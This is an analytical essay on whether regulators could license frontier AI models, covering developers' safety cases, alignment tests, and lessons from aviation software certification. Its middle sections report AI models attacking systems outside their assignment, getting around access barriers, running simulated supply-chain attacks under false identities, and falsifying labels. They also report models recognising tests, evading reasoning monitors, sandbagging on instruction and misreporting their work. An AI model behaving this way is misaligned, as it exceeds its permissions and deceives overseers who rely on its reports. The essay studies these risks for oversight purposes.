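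The authority would then need positive evidence that a capable model is safe to use. Developers can provide some for misuse. Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 4. These are separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat all the safeguards. They found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found remedies for them. To protect the model's weights from theft, the company put in place more than 100 controls. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues from this evidence that the company met its own standard.

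OpenAI's evidence for Astra is similar. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it would not stop a persistent attacker by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Developers therefore also watch for repeated attempts and restrict who can use the riskiest functions. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November it introduced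 a specialised model that security teams can apply to use, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

None of this proves that misuse is impossible, but a regulator could assess it much as the FDA assesses a risky drug whose use is restricted. The attacker is a person, so hired testers can imitate him, and the developer can repair a safeguard after somebody breaks it. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses this option, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

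For misalignment, where the possible attacker is the model itself, no equally strong evidence exists. A developer can still make a control argument, that its monitoring and restrictions would stop the model, but its testers then have to think of every strategy the model might use. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which covers models manipulating the developer's own staff, says such a claim is difficult to justify once a model's capabilities are comparable to those of human experts. The developer would then have to argue that the model is trustworthy, and Clymer and colleagues thought a cautious version of that argument would probably require fundamental research advances.

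Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. This argument may at first rely heavily on the limits of a model's capabilities, but later it should include monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but gives no guarantee, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The alignment tests that developers now publish, including those for Astra, are an attempt to supply the missing evidence.

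### The pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its rule before it had to apply it to the hardest cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that in the original version this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

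Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Making a strong argument for safety is now an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing it unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable model (one that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams) if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a less careful competitor is close behind. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances too, and its July version says that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

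Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

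The other reasons were political and practical. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it could have made the higher levels easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

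Critics thought Anthropic had given up a promise once it became hard to keep. Semafor's headline in February 2026 was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, ran *The end of voluntary pauses*. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had made a similar accusation in May 2025, as Anthropic was about to release Opus 4. Two months before that, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

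The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic may have been right that a pause by one company would achieve little, and the critics are right that such a promise protects nobody if the company can withdraw it when it starts to matter. OpenAI kept its rule for Critical models, but the rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and it began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical.

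A licensing law would remove some of Anthropic's reasons. It would bind domestic competitors equally, and a government that wanted stronger security could provide the help that RAND considers necessary. Foreign competitors would still be a problem. The zone of ambiguity would also remain, because a law would not make the tests more conclusive. Like Anthropic, a regulator would have to decide what to do with a model that has passed the easy tests for danger when nobody knows what passing them means.

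### Whether a margin makes the change gradual

One might object that approvals would not stop suddenly, because developers set their thresholds with a margin, so everyone has time to prepare when a model comes close to one. For example, Anthropic noticed improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether its next model, Opus 4, would need them.

A margin gives warning by making the inability argument fail earlier. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and the regulator requires models to stay below the dangerous level by a factor of *m*. The argument then fails *d* × log₂ *m* months before a model becomes dangerous. If *d* is 4 and *m* is 6, this is about 10 months. A margin of 36 would add only another 10. On the day a model enters the margin, the applicant goes from having a sufficient argument to having none, just as it would at the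 threshold itself.

It is also hard to say how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of how capabilities would develop, because "the science of evaluations" was not mature enough to determine the right size.

The objection is more persuasive about what a regulator could do with the warning. The regulator could license a model for some uses or users before others, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber functions, and could require developers to build safeguards while their models were still inside the margin. This could make the transition fairly smooth for misuse, since developers know roughly what to build. But ten months' notice helps with misalignment only if researchers can find a way to produce the missing evidence in that time.

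## What developers can show about alignment: risk reports and safety cases, 2025–2026

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents arguing that particular models are unlikely to do serious harm of their own accord. Neither company wrote them to obtain a licence, but an authority that demanded proof of alignment today would probably receive similar documents.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

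In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. For example, a model helping with safety research could quietly do the work badly or plant a flaw in the model that will replace it. They concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible."

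Anthropic's misalignment report on Opus 4 took six months. According to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, it required information from hundreds of people, ran to 60 pages and covered nine representative ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice. Opus 4 was not skilled enough at AI research for company policy to require such a report, so no decision depended on the result. Anthropic finished the text on 26 October, five months after releasing the model. An authority that required the report before release would have delayed Opus 4 by five months.

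The next version covered Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* builds its assessment of the model's alignment on three claims:

1. There was little reason to expect dangerous goals in the first place. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, on what the training rewarded, and on the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research.
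2. The alignment tests before release found no dangerous, coherent goals, and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Anthropic also argues that the training had done little to spoil the tests as a measure.
3. The model was unable to undermine those tests. The support for this includes its limited reliability on complex tasks, and an analysis of its evaluation awareness and of how realistic the tests were.

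The second claim is worth little unless the third is true, because a model that can fool its testers will also produce clean results. The third claim rests partly on the argument that the model is too unreliable to carry out a complicated deception, so it will weaken as models improve.

METR reviewed both reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed with the pilot report's overall assessment of the risk, which it restated as covering both internal and external use of Opus 4 and 4.1. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and five passages it had removed from the public text, and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but it wanted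 more analysis in places. It also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating AI research, and again expected the company to change the public version.

This scrutiny is substantive and improved the documents, but it is weaker than the FDA's review of a drug trial. METR saw only what Anthropic chose to share and had no power to refuse approval. After the pilot, METR said its own practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

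Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5, but in September 2026 it rated the risk "low" for Opus 5.5. The change is in the direction one would expect if the third claim gets harder to defend with each more capable model. Neither rating is a number, so a licensing authority that had approved Opus 5 because its risk was very low would have to decide whether "low" is acceptable without being able to tell from the ratings how much the risk had grown.

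### An argument for alignment on paper

The claims about Opus 4.6 depend on people being able to judge what a model does. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer could argue once the model's work is too hard for people to check. They imagine a model that does AI research inside the company that built it and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

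To make the model honest, the company trains it by debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of the model argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and the training rewards the winner. Suppose one copy says that a program of 2,000 lines is safe. The other only has to point to one dangerous line, and the judge only has to check that line. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally clever opponent, so the model learns to be honest. The safety case then consists of four claims:

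1. The model has become good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The model will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which the company uses it can tolerate some errors.

Nobody has established the first three. The first requires that the model try the behaviour that training is meant to reward. A model could preserve a bad habit by avoiding the alternative, which would leave training with nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and the sketch depends on a guarantee against it that nobody yet knows how to provide.

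The second claim fails if a dishonest copy can make an argument so long that its opponent suspects an error but cannot find it. It also fails if human judges keep making the same mistake, because the training then rewards whichever copy exploits it. To support the third claim, the company keeps training the model on new debates while using it, which should correct a slow decline in honesty. This training would do less against a model that behaves well for months and then changes abruptly when lying is most advantageous.

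The fourth claim differs from the others because the company can make it true by choosing the setting. If 0.1% of 10,000 research results are false, the ten false results may not matter if later experiments would expose them, but even one matters a great deal if it persuades the company to do something it cannot undo. The argument by Buhl and colleagues is therefore more useful to an authority that licenses internal research than to one that licenses a public release, where millions of users choose the setting.

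Good evidence for each of the four claims might still leave the overall case weak. If each claim were 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The sketch is useful to a regulator mainly as a list of what a developer would still have to find out. Theorists and experimenters can make progress on at least the second claim.

### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra

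OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large set of alignment tests and compares the model throughout with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed one of the tests after the break-in at Hugging Face. It gives the model hacking exercises that are extremely hard or impossible, and places a second copy of the answer in a system outside the assignment, where the model could steal it. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. When another test put a barrier in the model's way, such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

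OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to a certain point, let each model continue from there, and had a monitor grade what the model did. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

An authority could approve Astra on these results if it only required a model to be better aligned than the last one, but the 19% alone would be enough to reject Astra if the authority required a model to respect every restriction. OpenAI warns that even a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

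Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, illustrated that warning. AISI put Astra into simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes inserted malicious code into open-source software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack), although nobody had asked it to attack anything on the internet. In some runs it invented false identities or made honest contributions first to win the trust of the simulated developers.

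According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's and AISI's tests both measure whether a model stuck on a hard hacking task will attack something outside its assignment, but they rank the two models in opposite order. Some of the gap in AISI's figures may reflect skill, since a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts. Still, an authority with only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the problem was solved.

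The rate of out-of-scope attacks also depended on how the task was worded. The system card, whose counts differ from AISI's later figures, reports such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model would therefore meet a 1% limit under the second wording but far exceed it under the first, and not all real users will write careful instructions. On a separate question, AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being prompted to.

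### Models that recognise the test

All of these results are harder to interpret if the model knows it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run, so they altered how aware the model was of the test. Covert actions became rarer when it was aware and more common when it was not, which means that some of the good behaviour in such tests is a response to being tested.

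A year later, Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. In one task, the model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Astra may also have recognised tests more often than it wrote down.

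Better tests can reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in only 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model seemed to suspect a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is probably the best evidence in the card that the improvement is real, but everyday coding offers few chances to do something catastrophic. Developers can't give a model real control of a power grid, for example, so tests that offer such chances are usually less realistic, and the model is more likely to recognise them as tests.

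### Reasoning that monitors can no longer read

One response is to monitor the reasoning that models like Astra write out before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers run a second model over this text to look for signs of bad intentions. The method works only as long as the text reveals the reasons for what the model does, a property called monitorability.

OpenAI measures it with a score that depends on how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Multiplying these two rates is a simple way to combine them. A monitor that flags 80% of sabotage and clears 90% of honest work would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything would score 1 × 0 = 0.

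By this measure, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes it wrote almost nothing. In one test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was present, and it shortened its reasoning disproportionately. When OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch that. Astra can also do more without any written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that it hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and its actions, taken alone, were easier to monitor than Sol's. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the release.

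The decline also affects the evidence for Astra's alignment, because the monitor that raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in the coding tasks relied on the chain of thought. If it misses a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the comparison overstates Astra's improvement. To erase the improvement entirely, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be 34/73, or about 47%, of its rate for Sol. For example, if it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to catch only about 37% of Astra's for the true numbers to be equal. That would be a big drop, so Astra probably did behave better on these tasks, though perhaps by less than the flags suggest.

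OpenAI argued that it could release Astra despite the decline because its alignment tests had improved. People read the chain of thought because they don't fully trust the tests, so an authority might find this argument uncomfortable. OpenAI seems aware of the tension, and wrote that it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

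### Why a test can fail a model but not clear it

Alignment tests can still be useful. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of their results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), found the reasons compelling and credited OpenAI for announcing them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

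OpenAI could reject GPT-6.1 Astra without a theory of alignment because a developer needs to reproduce only one kind of bad behaviour to reject a model. To clear a model, the developer needs to know that it won't behave badly in any situation, including those nobody has tested. Clearing a model is also harder because a misaligned model has a reason to act aligned when it thinks it is being watched, whereas an aligned model has little reason to act misaligned.

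Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. A test exposes 80% of misaligned models that don't recognise it, exposes none that do, and wrongly fails 2% of aligned models. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model is misaligned after each result:

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | After a pass | After a fail |
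|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 91% |
| 50% | 13% | 83% |
| 95% | 20% | 33% |

In the middle row, a failure should change the authority's mind completely, while a pass lowers the estimated risk only from 20% to 13%. In the last row, a pass barely changes the estimate. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the others.

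The last row also shows that a failure is weaker evidence when the model recognizes the test, though it is still some evidence. AISI raised this problem about its own results. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. AISI could not rule this out, but it pointed out that in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

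Capability tests have an advantage over alignment tests because strong elicitation can bring out the best a model can do, and no equally good method draws out its worst behaviour. If the developer trains the model to misbehave, the test measures the effect of that training. Training it to behave well on the test has a similar problem, because the result then shows only how the model behaves on that test.

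A licensing rule that bars the release of any model that fails these tests is therefore workable now. It would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had not stopped it first. The tests don't establish whether a model that passes is aligned, so its release depends on the law's default. If the default is release, the law can be relied on only to screen out visibly bad models.

Such a screen would need rules about second attempts. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it hoped to train further models from the same base model. That is sensible engineering, but a developer that keeps training and testing will eventually get a pass. If a test catches 80% of misaligned candidates, the chance that at least one of three misaligned candidates passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An authority would therefore want to know about every candidate the developer tested, just as the FDA's advisers needed to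 know about both aducanumab trials.

It would also need to set in advance how bad a model's results must be to block its release. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Dishonest reporting had been one of the reasons its predecessor was held back. The problem may well have been milder this time, but OpenAI itself decided that it was mild enough. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks an unchanged score means that OpenAI is losing ground.

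### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model tries out actions and is rewarded for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen behaviour.

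Under the guidelines, developers should clean their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, so that training does not reward cheating. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to make that reasoning look good. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track how often a model recognises tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. Enforcing such a threshold would address Apollo's objection to the Astra results, but somebody would have to decide what level of recognition is acceptable.

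Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants developers to collect dissenting views before a run and to investigate and disclose serious incidents after it.

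Within weeks OpenAI was applying part of this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI thus has a small licensing system of its own, in which such a job is forbidden until researchers show that it is safe. They don't have to prove the model is aligned, because OpenAI accepts other evidence at this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so the company depends heavily on isolating and monitoring its models. These safeguards can justify running an untrusted model in research, but they give much less support for releasing the same model to the public.

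The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, which is the focus of most licensing proposals. Mowshowitz thought the list was good and far ahead of current practice, but he doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who are specialists in older industries, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the safety cases alignment researchers have proposed depart from established practice in safety-critical industries. An authority that borrowed the term from aviation might wrongly assume that an AI safety case was the same kind of document.

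Outside assessors could make up for some of this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims resemble Anthropic's about Opus 4.6, but an outsider will investigate them from the start. After the results for Astra, the fourth claim will be the hardest to support.

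The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise in September to give outsiders the same access as employees. A public authority with legal power to demand documents would not have to negotiate such terms.

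By December OpenAI wanted common standards for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well models can be monitored. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play.

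Monitorability would serve here as a reasonable surrogate endpoint for alignment, because misbehavior is easier to catch and correct when a model's reasoning is visible. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a strict criterion might soon block the release of the most capable models. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released weeks before, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.

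## Flight software: certifying how a product was built when testing cannot show that it is safe

Aviation regulators have approved flight software for decades without measuring whether its failure rate is within their safety limit, because no feasible test could do so. They rely instead on process certification, in which the manufacturer shows how carefully it specified, wrote and checked the software. An authority without a trustworthy test of alignment might want to do the same for AI models.

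### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

American and European rules for large aircraft require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which regulators generally take to mean less than about one failure in a billion flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of the figure. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If the design has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none of them should be expected in that time, each must occur less than once in a billion hours.

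The rule for Alder's clean tests also applies to hours of flight. If failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). This falls to 5% when *T* is about 3/*λ*, so the manufacturer needs about 3/*λ* hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *λ*. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running for one unit. A test fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

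NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. One of two possible shortcuts they examined was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that removing 23 bugs would be enough, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

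The other shortcut was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately may still make mistakes on the same ones.

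Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who is confident about the next billion hours after seeing that test must already have been confident before it.

### What DO-178C asks for instead

The aviation industry's software standard set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors. Its drafters had looked for a way to estimate that probability and openly concluded that no available method deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the result as "some other, insufficient method of certification".

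The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. RTCA, an American standards organisation, publishes it jointly with a European counterpart, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way, but not the only way, to get software approved. A manufacturer first works out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. The failure rates below come from guidance on the aircraft rules, because DO-178C contains no such limits.

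| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
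| D | Minor: some inconvenience or extra work | – | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | – | 0 | 0 |

In an independent check, someone other than the person who wrote a requirement or a piece of code verifies it. Developers also have to document traceability, which means recording the links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to code to find requirements that nobody implemented, and from code to requirements to find code that serves no requirement.

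Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software deploys the wing spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but a well-chosen set of 11 tests can meet the criterion. Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, the rule forces developers to write very detailed requirements, because they must derive the tests from the requirements and still cover all the code, and that any code the tests never reach is suspect.

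All this fits Ball's description of aviation certification as a set of statements about subsystems, but the FAA doesn't approve software by itself. It certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because many dangerous situations arise when parts that work individually interact unexpectedly.

### Whether the process works

No theorem links any of these activities to a failure rate. The objectives concern whether the code correctly implements its requirements, and nobody has derived one failure in a billion hours from meeting 71 of them, or one in 100,000 from meeting 62. Rushby describes a possible bridge, which he and others have worked on. Leaving out some technicalities,

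P(failure) ≤ P(flawed) × P(failure, if flawed)

where "flawed" means that the software contains any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Careful development lowers the first factor, and a long run of clean tests lowers the second. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is flawed and typically want tests showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that flawed software will fail, which leaves the development process to do all the work.

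Rushby doubts that the process is as good as this implies. Judging by known incidents, he thinks recent flight software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although they take no credit for this under the standard. If that testing keeps the second factor below 1 in 1,000, the process would only need to keep the chance of a flaw below about 1 in 10,000 to account for the observed record.

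The main support for the standard is the industry's accident record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a paper on the previous version, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of one on a passenger flight to a software failure. He found this comforting but surprising, because no public data explained it. One study he cites found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software.

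Other things may deserve much of the credit. Rushby mentions that investigators study every accident and publish what they learn, that aircraft designs change slowly, and that the few companies involved have long experience. Pilots have also made up for faults. When a failed sensor unit disrupted the flight of a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that companies trying to save money will drop an activity that matters, since nobody knows which ones do. He proposed having teams verify the same open-source program to successive levels of the standard and counting the defects found at each level.

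Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and complained that the industry had missed the chance to collect such evidence. They thought that compliance-based schemes give people little reason to learn which practices work. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, similarly write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. Holloway has started to write out the safety argument that DO-178C leaves unstated in *Making the Implicit Explicit*. Ashmore adds in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure reliability in some cases, and that they may then miss ways of reducing the risk if they only follow a standard.

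### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor made the nose appear too high relative to the airflow. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

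Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the middle of the five categories. It assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within about four seconds. The classification exempted Boeing from the more detailed failure analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic failures, and allowed it to let the system depend on a single sensor. At the tolerable rate for a major failure, one in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 350 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about ten such failures a year. That may be acceptable if pilots always recover, but not if they often fail to.

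Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure, which also set off several other warnings that the Lion Air crew had to deal with at the same time. The US House committee that investigated the crashes reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing later increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the classification.

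The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. Aviation has long used such arrangements. The argument for them, as Rushby gives it, is that insiders know a system better than outside reviewers do and supply far more staff than the regulator could. But these employees also depend on the company for their jobs. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

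Boeing failed to follow the process in at least one respect. In 2021, to settle a criminal charge, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. But even perfect compliance with the software standard would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the software met its requirements. The requirements were wrong, and they relied on a mistaken assumption about pilots.

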